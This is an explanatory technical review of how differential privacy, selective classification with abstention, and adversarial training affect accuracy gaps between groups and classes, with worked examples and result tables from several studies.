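DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a method from Esipova and colleagues, needs no group labels. It scales all gradients by a common factor, chosen to bring every gradient below an adjustable threshold, instead of clipping only the long ones.

In the tests by Demelius and colleagues, this method usually matched or beat standard DP-SGD, but its benefits depended on the dataset, metric and settings. After tuning, it cut the accuracy gap between the digits from 36.3 points to 25.6, still far above the ordinary model's 8.8. With some settings, it widened this gap. The gap on CelebA fell from 9.3 points to 8. On most other datasets, the method did not significantly narrow the gap after tuning.

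Kulynych and colleagues instead change how often training uses each group. Their method, importance sampling, chooses each example with a probability inversely proportional to its group's share of the data. If two groups supply 90% and 10% of the examples, each minority example is nine times as likely as a majority one to enter a batch, so the two groups contribute about equally. The method needs group labels and the groups' shares. Using minority examples more often also increases their privacy risk, which the privacy calculation has to account for.

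Importance sampling often fails in large ordinary networks because they can memorize the minority's training examples without doing better on new ones. Private training limits the difference between training and test behavior, so an improvement on the training data is more likely to carry over to new data. In an experiment on CelebA, importance sampling barely changed test accuracy on blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, in an ordinary network but raised it in a private one. The theory is weaker than this result because the proven limit on the difference is the same as the limit on memorization, which is already loose at an epsilon of 1.

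### The privacy cost of tuning

Every private model that developers train while searching for good settings reveals something about the data. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues cautiously estimated that their search added 22 to the final model's epsilon of 5, for a total of 27. An epsilon of 27 allows one person's record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 500 billion. They gave the untuned private model the full 27 for its single training run, and it still did worse than the tuned model.

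Borrowing settings from an ordinary model does not avoid the privacy loss from tuning, because those settings also depend on the private data and nobody has accounted for what they reveal. Demelius and colleagues did not include this loss in their epsilon of 5. They cite evidence that real leakage from tuning is much smaller than the theoretical limits, and note that methods for private tuning are still immature.

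Stricter privacy can also narrow a gap by making the model bad for everyone, as earlier studies found when private models became nearly random. One of the poorly tuned models for Adult closed a gap in the same way, by predicting that nobody earned over $50,000. This cut the difference between men's and women's predicted rates of high income from 18 points to zero, but the predictions were much more accurate for women than for men. The X-ray models remained useful even under strict privacy, and their largest gaps on MIMIC-CXR were wider at an epsilon of 0.5 than at 8.

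## Selective classification and confident errors on minority groups

Selective classification withholds a model's predictions when their confidence falls below a threshold, usually so that a person can decide those cases. Unlike pruning and private training, it does not change the model itself, so it can harm a group only by withholding too many of the group's predictions, or by keeping incorrect ones while withholding correct ones.

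### Accuracy at a threshold

For a classifier with two labels, Jones and colleagues calculate confidence from p, the probability the model gives to the label it chooses:

confidence = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

Confidence is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is about 88% and 2 when p is about 98%. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model labels, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs.

The margin combines confidence with correctness. It equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong, so a confident mistake has a large negative margin. At a threshold τ, the model is right on inputs with a margin of at least τ, wrong on those with a margin of −τ or lower, and abstains on everything in between. Therefore:

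accuracy at τ = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

The denominator is the coverage. Suppose each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The table shows a majority and two possible minorities.

| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Right and kept | Wrong and kept | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
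| Majority | 90% | 61.1% | 1.1% | 62% | 98% |
| Minority, first case | 60% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 33% | 68% |
| Minority, second case | 40% | 10.5% | 22.8% | 33% | 32% |

In the first case, abstention lowers both groups' error rates by about 8 percentage points, so the gap between them stays at 30 points. But the majority's error rate falls from 10% to under 2%, while the minority's falls only from 40% to 32%, so the minority's error rate goes from 4 times the majority's to about 17 times.

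In the second case, abstention lowers the minority's accuracy. If the minority makes up a tenth of the data, overall accuracy still rises from 85% to 94%, so a developer who checks only the average would see an improvement.

### The group-agnostic reference

An unchanged gap of 30 points might seem neutral, but Jones and colleagues hold abstention to a stricter standard. Their group-agnostic reference makes exactly as many right and wrong predictions as the real selective classifier, but spreads them across groups without favour. It keeps the same share of every group's correct predictions, and the same share of every group's wrong ones:

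reference accuracy = (a × group accuracy) / (a × group accuracy + b × group error)

Here a is the share of all correct predictions that the real classifier keeps, and b is the same share for all wrong predictions. In the first case, where the minority is again a tenth of the data, a is 66% and b is 16%. The reference would raise the minority's accuracy from 60% to 86% and the majority's from 90% to 97%, which would shrink the gap from 30 points to 11.

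The real classifier does much worse on the minority group because its confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones less well for that group. It keeps 38% of its correct predictions and 26% of its wrong ones for the minority, compared with 68% and 11% for the majority.

Nobody could build the reference in practice, because it requires knowing which predictions are correct. Jones and colleagues treat it as the least one might hope for. They also describe a "Robin Hood" reference, which narrows the accuracy gap between groups as far as possible while keeping the same numbers of right and wrong predictions.

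### Results on five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested ordinary networks on five datasets in which earlier research had found spurious correlations. They defined the worst group as the combination of label and attribute with the lowest accuracy before the networks abstained on any examples.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Falls |
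| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the group with the lowest accuracy tends to be blond men, the more confident the model was about someone in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

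Selective classification can raise a group's accuracy and still leave it further behind other groups. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Abstention cut the next-worst group's error rate by over three-quarters but the worst group's by less than a third.

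The worst group fell well short of the group-agnostic reference on every dataset. Results were similar with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times while randomly switching off some units and treats stable outputs as confident.

Jones and colleagues chose these datasets because models were known to take shortcuts on them. In the X-ray data, they strengthened the shortcut by selecting training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. Their results show what abstention can do when a model relies on a shortcut, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

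### What the shape of the margins explains

Jones and colleagues proved conditions under which accuracy must rise or fall steadily as the threshold increases. Their first result applies to symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the share of margins at or below a given value curves downwards to the left of the mean. Each equal step left into the tail therefore removes at least as large a proportion of the remaining margins as the step before. Normal distributions and symmetric mixtures of two of them have this property.

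For such a distribution, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily if it starts lower. This happens because raising the threshold trims both tails, and the tail that starts further from the mean shrinks faster. In the 60% case with a threshold of 1, the remaining correct predictions start 0.75 standard deviations from the mean and the wrong ones start 1.25 away, so a higher threshold removes a larger proportion of the wrong ones. In the 40% case, the two distances are swapped, so a higher threshold removes a larger proportion of the correct ones.

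This fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. A second result extends the rule to some skewed distributions. If accuracy rises steadily for a symmetric distribution, it still does when the distribution is skewed towards correct predictions, and a steady fall likewise continues when the skew is towards errors.

Neither result covers the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Their accuracy was above 50% at full coverage, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, and their accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage dropped. This can happen in a hypothetical group of 100 people where the model is right about 60 with a confidence of 1.5, wrong about 20 with a confidence of 0.5, and wrong about 20 with a confidence of 3. Accuracy is 60% without abstention. Abstaining below a confidence of 1 removes the low-confidence errors and raises accuracy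 to 75%, but abstaining below 2 leaves only the 20 confident errors, so accuracy drops to zero.

Other results compare the worst group with the group-agnostic reference. If every group starts above 50%, matching the reference at all thresholds requires that:

density of margins at zero, worst group / others ≥ error rate, worst group / others

A threshold removes barely confident predictions first, and the left side compares how common these are in the two groups. In the 60% case, the minority has 4 times the majority's error rate but only 2.2 times as many barely confident predictions, so it falls behind the reference as soon as abstention begins. A larger baseline gap makes the condition harder to meet.

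Suppose the two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution, except that one group's is shifted towards errors. Then the worse group cannot beat the reference at any threshold. The worked example fits this description, and the margins in CheXpert-device came close to it. If the distributions also differ in width, the worse group can match the reference only if its margins are less spread out than the other group's. On Waterbirds, the worse group's margins were more spread out.

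The theorems take the margins as given and do not explain why training produces a particular margin distribution. Jones and colleagues leave that question open.

### How a shortcut produces confident errors

Spurious correlations are one possible explanation. Suppose a network estimates the log-odds of fluid around the lung by adding up evidence, and has learned to subtract 3 when there is no chest tube. Three untreated patients have fluid but no chest tube, and the signs on their X-rays add 1, 2 and 4.

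| Signs of fluid | Total evidence | Probability given to fluid | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | Wrong, 88% confident |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | Wrong, 73% confident |
| 4 | +1 | 73% | Right, 73% confident |

With an 80% threshold, the model abstains on the second and third patients and keeps only its wrong prediction for the first. For these patients, low confidence means the real signs of disease are strong enough to compete with the shortcut. The model is most confident when nothing contradicts the shortcut, so abstention removes the predictions that were right or nearly right.

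*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a simple classifier that separates points on a plane. A spurious feature tilts the decision boundary, creating a large region where the classifier is confidently wrong and has few training points to correct it.

When the shortcut works perfectly in the training data, a network's confidence can become useless for detecting its errors. In an experiment with handwritten digits in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), the networks in an ensemble were fully confident about almost every test image yet gave different answers. Comparing several networks could reveal errors that a threshold on one network's confidence would miss.

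### Abstention in models that match images with text

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested newer models that classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions. They did not train the models on Waterbirds. They used either descriptions naming 200 bird species, which they sorted into water birds and land birds, or just the words "waterbird" and "landbird". The table shows the error rate of whichever group did worst at each target coverage.

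| Model | Descriptions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Simple | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Simple | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Simple | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

As abstention increased, worst-group error fell where it was below 50% and rose where it was above 50%, as the first theorem of Jones and colleagues suggests. The rise for SigLIP is small enough to be due to chance. Overall error fell in all six cases. At 80% coverage, the worst group had clearly higher error than the group-agnostic reference in five of the six. For example, OpenAI CLIP with species names had a worst-group error of 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference.

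The researchers also pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the best-matching label and the runner-up. When they used species names, switching between land and water changed this gap 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The background therefore affected both the models' choice of label and their confidence.

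Coverage also varied between groups. With species names and a target of 80%, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. Sahoo and colleagues reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points by measuring confidence with the best label's own score instead of its lead. But this raised overall error by about 2 points, because the new measure was worse at detecting mistakes.

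Results differed on their second dataset, NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. With either measure of confidence, the worst setting did not do clearly worse than the reference, and the alternative measure raised that setting's error by 5 to 7 points. For OpenAI CLIP, the alternative measure did no better than adding random noise to the confidence scores. Noise always makes coverage more equal because it makes abstention partly random, so Sahoo and colleagues argue that any fairer measure of confidence should have to outperform it. None of the groups they studied is demographic.

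### Group DRO and separate thresholds

A large baseline gap makes the group-agnostic reference hard to match, so Jones and colleagues tried to close the gap before abstention. They used group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group:

group DRO loss = the largest of the groups' average losses

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, even if that group makes up only 1% of the data and would have little effect on ordinary training. The method needs group labels during training, but not afterwards. It fails if a large network memorizes its training data, because every group's training loss then approaches zero, leaving no worst-off group to help. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, solved this by using unusually strong penalties on large weights or by stopping training early. Worst-group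 accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

With group DRO models, abstention raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, though it fell slightly short of the reference on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO is designed only to make losses similar across groups, but it also made the worst group's margins much more similar to those of other groups. This similarity in margins explains the improvement better than equal starting accuracy alone.

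Two MultiNLI groups were exceptions. Their accuracy fell when the model answered fewer than 1% of their examples. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident predictions in these groups and found that 17 of the examples were mislabeled, so the model may often have been right.

Another option is to keep the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested this on a related technique, in which the model returns a set of possible labels instead of abstaining. The set should contain the right label 90% of the time. In a task with two labels, returning both amounts to abstaining. With one shared threshold, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of those showing water birds on land.

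Separate thresholds closed most of that gap without retraining. Depending on the training method, the worst group's rate varied by up to 36 points under a shared threshold but by less than 3 points with separate thresholds. In one setting, an ordinary model with separate thresholds reached 85%, about the same as a robustly trained model with a shared threshold.

This success carries over only partly to selective classification. A large enough set will always include the right label, but an abstention threshold only determines which of the model's existing predictions are kept. In the worked example, lowering the minority's threshold from 1 to about 0.5 would raise its coverage to the majority's 62%, but its accuracy would fall from 68% to 64%. Raising the threshold until the minority reached 90% accuracy would leave fewer than one in 10,000 of its cases with a prediction. For the minority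 that starts at 40% accuracy, every increase in the threshold lowers accuracy.

Setting separate thresholds well also requires enough data from each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) adds that separate guarantees for each group do not amount to a guarantee for all groups at once. If each of ten groups has a 1% chance of exceeding its error limit, the chance that at least one will exceed it is close to 10%. The paper proposes a method that makes each group's test stricter to allow for this.

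### Who is referred to a human

So far, the comparison has counted only the predictions the model makes. In the worked example, the model also abstains on 67% of the minority and 38% of the majority. Whether this is a further harm depends on what happens to the people it abstains on.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this through a legal analysis of hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending in the United Kingdom. An applicant from a group with sparse credit records is more likely to receive an uncertain prediction, and so to wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgment. Two equally creditworthy people could therefore go through different processes because the lender has less data on one of their groups.

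The human may not decide better, either. In both examples the model predicts a future event, so the loan officer or judge cannot look up the answer. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human decisions to override a prediction were no better than chance or favoured people already advantaged. A few decision-makers did outperform the model, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them beforehand. However, judges normally sentence without an algorithm, so a defendant whom the model does not score is not obviously worse off.

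Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic at a disadvantage. The organization must then show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold could easily fail this test because less restrictive alternatives exist. The organization could correct the model's confidence for the affected group, use separate thresholds, or show the uncertain prediction with a warning.

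They prefer the warning on legal grounds, because everyone goes through the same process and the prediction remains available. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions. A loan officer who sees a warning beside a favourable prediction might reject the applicant out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty, leaving that person worse off than with no warning. Judges in Wisconsin already receive written warnings with one reoffending score, and Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these make judges much more sceptical.

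Abstention can also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to avoid making decisions about people it would rather not serve.

### When abstention rates differ

Small groups do not always have higher abstention rates. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly, using about 149,000 answers from 1,493 pupils. Abstaining on the least certain 20% of predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3 percentage points, from about 72%.

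The models abstained on 19–22% of predictions for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate ranged from 16% to 23% across four ability levels and was lowest for the weakest pupils. It differed more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. Mitton and colleagues attribute this to harder questions and do not consider it unfair.

However, groups with equal abstention rates may not benefit equally. The two minorities in the worked example have the same coverage, but one gains 8 points of accuracy and the other loses 8. The gender comparison covered how often the models abstained, not how accurate their remaining predictions were. The low abstention rate for the weakest pupils is not clearly a benefit either, because the models tended to be very confident when they predicted failure on hard questions.

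O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, explain why minorities often face more abstention. They divided the people in the Adult census data into cells whose members had identical records. Among non-white people, 37% were in cells of 25 people or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A careful estimate from a small cell has to be less certain. One standard formula estimates the rate of an outcome as:

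(cases observed + 1) / (people observed + 2)

If nobody in a cell of three has a high income, the estimated rate of high income is 20%. If nobody in a cell of 100 does, it is about 1%. A 90% confidence threshold would therefore keep the prediction for the larger cell and drop the one for the smaller cell, even though neither cell contains a high earner.

When a model has low confidence on a minority group because it had little data on that group, it will abstain too often. Lowering the confidence threshold for the group would help with this. It would do little when the model applies a shortcut to the group, because the model is then wrong with high confidence.

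O'Neill and Costello's classifier uses broader groups to make predictions for small cells and abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers. For example, if exactly 50 of 100 people with identical records have high incomes, neither "high" nor "low" is a defensible prediction for all of them. On the cases it predicted, the classifier was more accurate than the ordinary models on all three datasets.

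### Methods for fairer abstention

Abstaining on uncertain cases does not by itself make decisions more equal. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark that compares ways of measuring uncertainty, abstaining lowered overall error but did not balance predictions between demographic groups. On five of the benchmark's six fairness measures, the best methods did not abstain.

In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) predicted high or low income from US census data and let the model abstain on the 20% of cases it was least certain about. Overall accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the false negative rate, the share of high earners the model labels as low earners, fell only for white men and rose for the other groups. It was 40 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men.

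One likely reason is that the model's training data included fewer high earners from the other groups. The model would then tend to have low confidence when it correctly predicted a high income for a Black woman and high confidence when it predicted a low one, so a threshold would remove more of the correct high-income predictions.

Their alternative also abstains on predictions that look unfair. It works as follows:

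1. Look for patterns in which the model treats a group differently from people with similar jobs, ages or education.
2. If a person fits such a pattern, find the ten most similar white men in the training data and the ten most similar people from other groups.
3. Treat a low-income prediction as unfair if high incomes are more than 30 points more common among those white men.
4. Abstain if the model is confident in the unfair prediction, and reverse the prediction if it is not.

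This method reduced the range in false negative rates to 20 points. Its accuracy was 80%, between that of ordinary abstention and that of no abstention. The benefit was smaller on a second dataset, about reoffending. A reviewer can also see why the model abstained. In one case, the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so a low income was plausible. In another case, the men matched the woman on both, which gave the reviewer a reason to overrule the model.

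Other methods build limits directly into the rule for when to abstain. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, derived the most accurate classifier possible under limits on both unfairness and abstention. Their experiments showed that moderate abstention can avoid the loss of accuracy that usually comes with making predictions fairer.

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, address both of the harms in this section. They cap each group's abstention rate and require that no group's error exceed its original level by more than a small allowance. They also limit the gap between groups on a chosen fairness measure. An optimization program finds the best abstentions for the training data and may also reverse some predictions. A second model then learns to imitate these choices on new cases.

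They worked out when all these limits can hold together. Suppose the share of qualified people is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, the original error rate is 10% in both, and the shares receiving a favourable prediction may differ by at most 5 points. The model must be allowed to abstain on at least 5.6% of the group with more qualified people. If the shares receiving a favourable prediction may differ by 10 points, the model doesn't need to abstain.

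For two other measures, which compare error rates between groups, Yin and colleagues proved that a solution always exists, even with no abstentions. But the program knows the correct answers in the training data and can reverse every mistake, so little can be inferred from this result about new cases. On new cases, the limits hold only to the extent that the second model correctly imitates the program's choices, which the researchers could test only by experiment.

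## How adversarial training moves the decision boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives it the wrong label. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, an attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. These changes were enough to make an ordinary network mislabel essentially every test image.

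Small changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because they add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values. If a network's score for "cat" were a weighted sum of these values, an attacker could move each one slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and thousands of tiny reductions could outweigh the real evidence of a cat.

### Training on the worst allowed change

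Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

choose the weights that minimize the average of (the highest loss that any allowed change to the example can cause)

The maximization in brackets is the attack, and the minimization is the training. Nobody can calculate the highest loss exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a loop called projected gradient descent:

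1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, instead of each weight.
3. Move every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has gone beyond the limit, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 10 or 20 times.
6. Take an ordinary training step on the altered image, with its correct label.

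If an attack changes a colour value in steps of 2 and must stay within 8 of the starting value, it can raise a value of 100 to at most 108.

The loop could miss changes that raise the loss much more, so Mądry and colleagues attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each. Each image's final losses were nearly the same, which suggests that worse changes are at least hard to find with gradients. They also found that adversarial training needs larger networks. A robust decision boundary has to keep its distance from the examples as well as separate the classes, which can require a more complicated shape.

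### Standard error and robust error

Adversarial training calls for two error rates. Standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong when an attacker may alter each input within the limit. Since the attacker can also leave an input alone, robust error is never lower than standard error. The difference between them is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push across:

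robust error = standard error + boundary error

For example, Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a standard error of 34.8% and a robust error of 82.7% on cats, so its boundary error was 47.9%.

### Results for ten classes of equal size

The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, ordered by the ordinary network's standard error. The ordinary network had a robust error of 100% on every class.

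| Class | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, adversarial | Rise in points | Multiplied by | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 | 66.4% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 68.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.6 | 3.4 | 74.7% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 47.0% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 51.5% |
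| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.2 | 2.2 | 42.3% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.7 | 2.9 | 44.9% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 | 34.3% |

Adversarial training reduced standard accuracy most on the four hardest classes, each of which lost at least 14 percentage points. No other class lost more than 8. The pattern is weaker when measured by the proportional increase in errors, which grew by factors of 2.7 to 3.6 on the four hardest classes and 1.8 to 3.4 on the other six. The large estimated increase for cars, the easiest class, is imprecise because the ordinary network misclassified only about 18 of the 1,000 car images in the test set.

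Adversarial training also benefited the classes unequally. Robust error fell by 66 percentage points for cars but only 17 for cats. Because it started at 100% for every class, these drops are the same in points and in proportion. Cats lost the most standard accuracy, at least in percentage points, and gained the least protection.

Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with a wider network, another type of limit on the attacker, and randomized smoothing, a defence that uses random noise instead of adversarial examples. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ordinary network was worst at "3" and "8". On those two digits, adversarial training raised standard error the most and lowered robust error the least.

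The same classes are also weak in other adversarially trained networks. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from a public benchmark, trained with various methods. Their score, based on how far the correct label leads the runner-up, gives a lower limit on how much an attacker would need to change an image to fool the model. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Cars had the highest in ten. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) likewise reports that cats and deer were the most vulnerable classes under two standard forms of adversarial training.

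Shah and colleagues found a larger gap between the best and worst classes' scores in models with higher average scores, and concluded that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally. But their figures show the reverse when inequality is measured relative to the average. The model with the highest average score had the lowest Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality, at 0.105. The five models with the lowest averages had coefficients between 0.19 and 0.33.

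### Class gaps in ordinary networks

The ordinary network trained by Xu and colleagues had six times as much error on cats as on cars, although they described the differences between classes in ordinary networks as negligible. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that different types of ordinary network did well and badly on very similar classes in CIFAR-10, and that changing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the strength of weight decay made almost no difference. The pattern therefore seems to come from the images rather than from a particular network or its training settings.

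They attribute it to classes that resemble each other. Their ordinary network often mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, at similar rates. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories, most confusions were between classes in the same category. For example, a network might confuse two kinds of people but hardly ever confused people with reptiles.

Adversarial training widened the existing accuracy gaps. In an ordinary ResNet-56 with an overall accuracy of 92.9%, accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below the average. In an adversarially trained version with an overall accuracy of 78.9%, it was about 30 points below. However, the worst class's error rate went from about 2.3 to about 2.4 times the average. Roughly tripling the error on every class would produce most of the wider gap.

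Xu and colleagues asked whether the wider gap is just a by-product of lower average accuracy. They tried to answer this with a theoretical case in which adversarial training barely changes the average error but still shifts errors from one class to the other.

### Two classes on a line

In this theory, two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite centres, and one class is more spread out than the other. Xu and colleagues proved that the best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, so the only remaining choice is where to put the threshold. The problem therefore works the same way with a single feature.

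Suppose the wide class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the narrow class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns everything to the right of a threshold t to the wide class. Average error is lowest where the two bell curves have the same height:

½ exp(−(t − 2)²/8) = exp(−(t + 2)²/2)

Taking logarithms turns this into 3t² + 20t + 12 = 8 ln 2, and the relevant solution is t ≈ −0.34. The threshold is closer to the narrow class because the wide class's examples spread further towards the middle. Even so, the classifier misclassifies 12.1% of the wide class and 4.8% of the narrow one.

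Now suppose an attacker can move any example by up to 1. The best attack moves wide-class examples to the left and narrow-class examples to the right. This is equivalent to an ordinary problem with means of 1 and −1. The equation becomes 3t² + 10t + 3 = 8 ln 2, and the best threshold moves to t ≈ 0.24.

| Training | Threshold | Standard error, wide | Standard error, narrow | Robust error, wide | Robust error, narrow |
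|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 12.1% | 4.8% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 18.9% | 1.3% | 35.2% | 10.8% |

Average standard error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 points to 18. Lower average accuracy cannot explain the larger gap, because the narrow class becomes more accurate while the wide class becomes less accurate.

### Why the boundary moves into the wide class

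At the ordinary threshold, the two classes have equally many examples at the boundary, so a small shift helps one class as much as it harms the other. Once the attacker can move examples by 1, a small shift instead affects the examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The narrow class has about twice as many examples at that distance because it is more tightly packed. Moving the threshold 0.1 to the right protects another 3.1% of the narrow class and exposes another 1.6% of the wide class. Average robust error therefore falls, and training keeps moving the threshold to the right until the two effects balance again.

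This happens whenever the classes differ in spread. If the wide class's standard deviation is K times the narrow one's, the proof by Xu and colleagues implies that the threshold moves by at least (K − 1)/(K + 1) times the size of the perturbation. When K is 2, the threshold moves by at least a third of the perturbation's size. In the example, it moves by 0.58. When K is 1, the classes are equally spread out and the threshold does not move.

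Equalizing the classes' errors would require shifting the threshold the other way. In the example, both classes have a standard error of 9.1% when the threshold is at −0.67, to the left of the ordinary threshold. But average robust error is then 28.6%, compared with 23.0% after adversarial training. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) uses the same kind of two-class problem to argue that fair training and robust training pull the decision boundary in opposite directions.

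### What the theory gets wrong, and a possible repair

The one-feature example conflicts with the CIFAR-10 results in two ways. It predicts that adversarial training lowers standard error on the easy class, but standard error rose on all ten classes. It also predicts that the hard class becomes less robust, but robust error fell even for cats.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge the first conflict and extend their theory to explain it. They call a feature robust if its class averages are further from zero than the attacker can move them, and non-robust if the attacker can push them past zero. An ordinary classifier uses both kinds, because many weak features together are highly informative. An adversarially trained classifier ignores the non-robust features, so it loses information about every class. Xu and colleagues argue that the wide class then loses more accuracy than the narrow one.

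Adding 48 weak features to the worked example shows how this could happen. Each has a mean of 0.5 for the wide class and −0.5 for the narrow class, with the same standard deviations as before. The attacker can still change every feature by up to 1.

| Training | Standard error, wide | Standard error, narrow | Robust error, wide | Robust error, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 0.2% | 75% | Almost 100% |
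| Adversarial | 18.9% | 1.3% | 35% | 11% |

The ordinary classifier is now very accurate but easy to attack. Adversarial training discards the weak features, which leaves the same one-feature problem as before. This raises standard error for both classes, but much more for the wide one, and lowers robust error for both, but much more for the narrow one. The same pattern appears in CIFAR-10, although the size of each change in this example depends on the invented numbers.

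The extended theory is much simpler than a real network. It has only two classes, so every misclassified example from one is assigned to the other, while a network can mistake a cat for any of nine other classes. The classifier is also linear. A neural network can curve its boundary to reduce errors on one class without adding as many to another, and more capacity may make this easier. After adversarial training, the wider network had a standard error of 24.6% on cats, compared with 34.8% for the narrower one, although errors on dogs hardly changed. The theory also assumes classes of equal size, so it does not by itself show what happens to a minority group.

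### Larger perturbations

If protecting examples pushes the boundary into the hard class, training against larger perturbations should push it further. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested this by training networks with four different limits on CIFAR-10. They then attacked all the networks with the same limit, 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. These are their results for a ResNet-50, with accuracy under a single-step attack:

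| Limit in training | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Stronger adversarial training made the network more robust overall, with ships gaining 28 points of accuracy, but less robust on cats and deer. In the comparison with an ordinary network, those two classes had gained accuracy, but less than the others.

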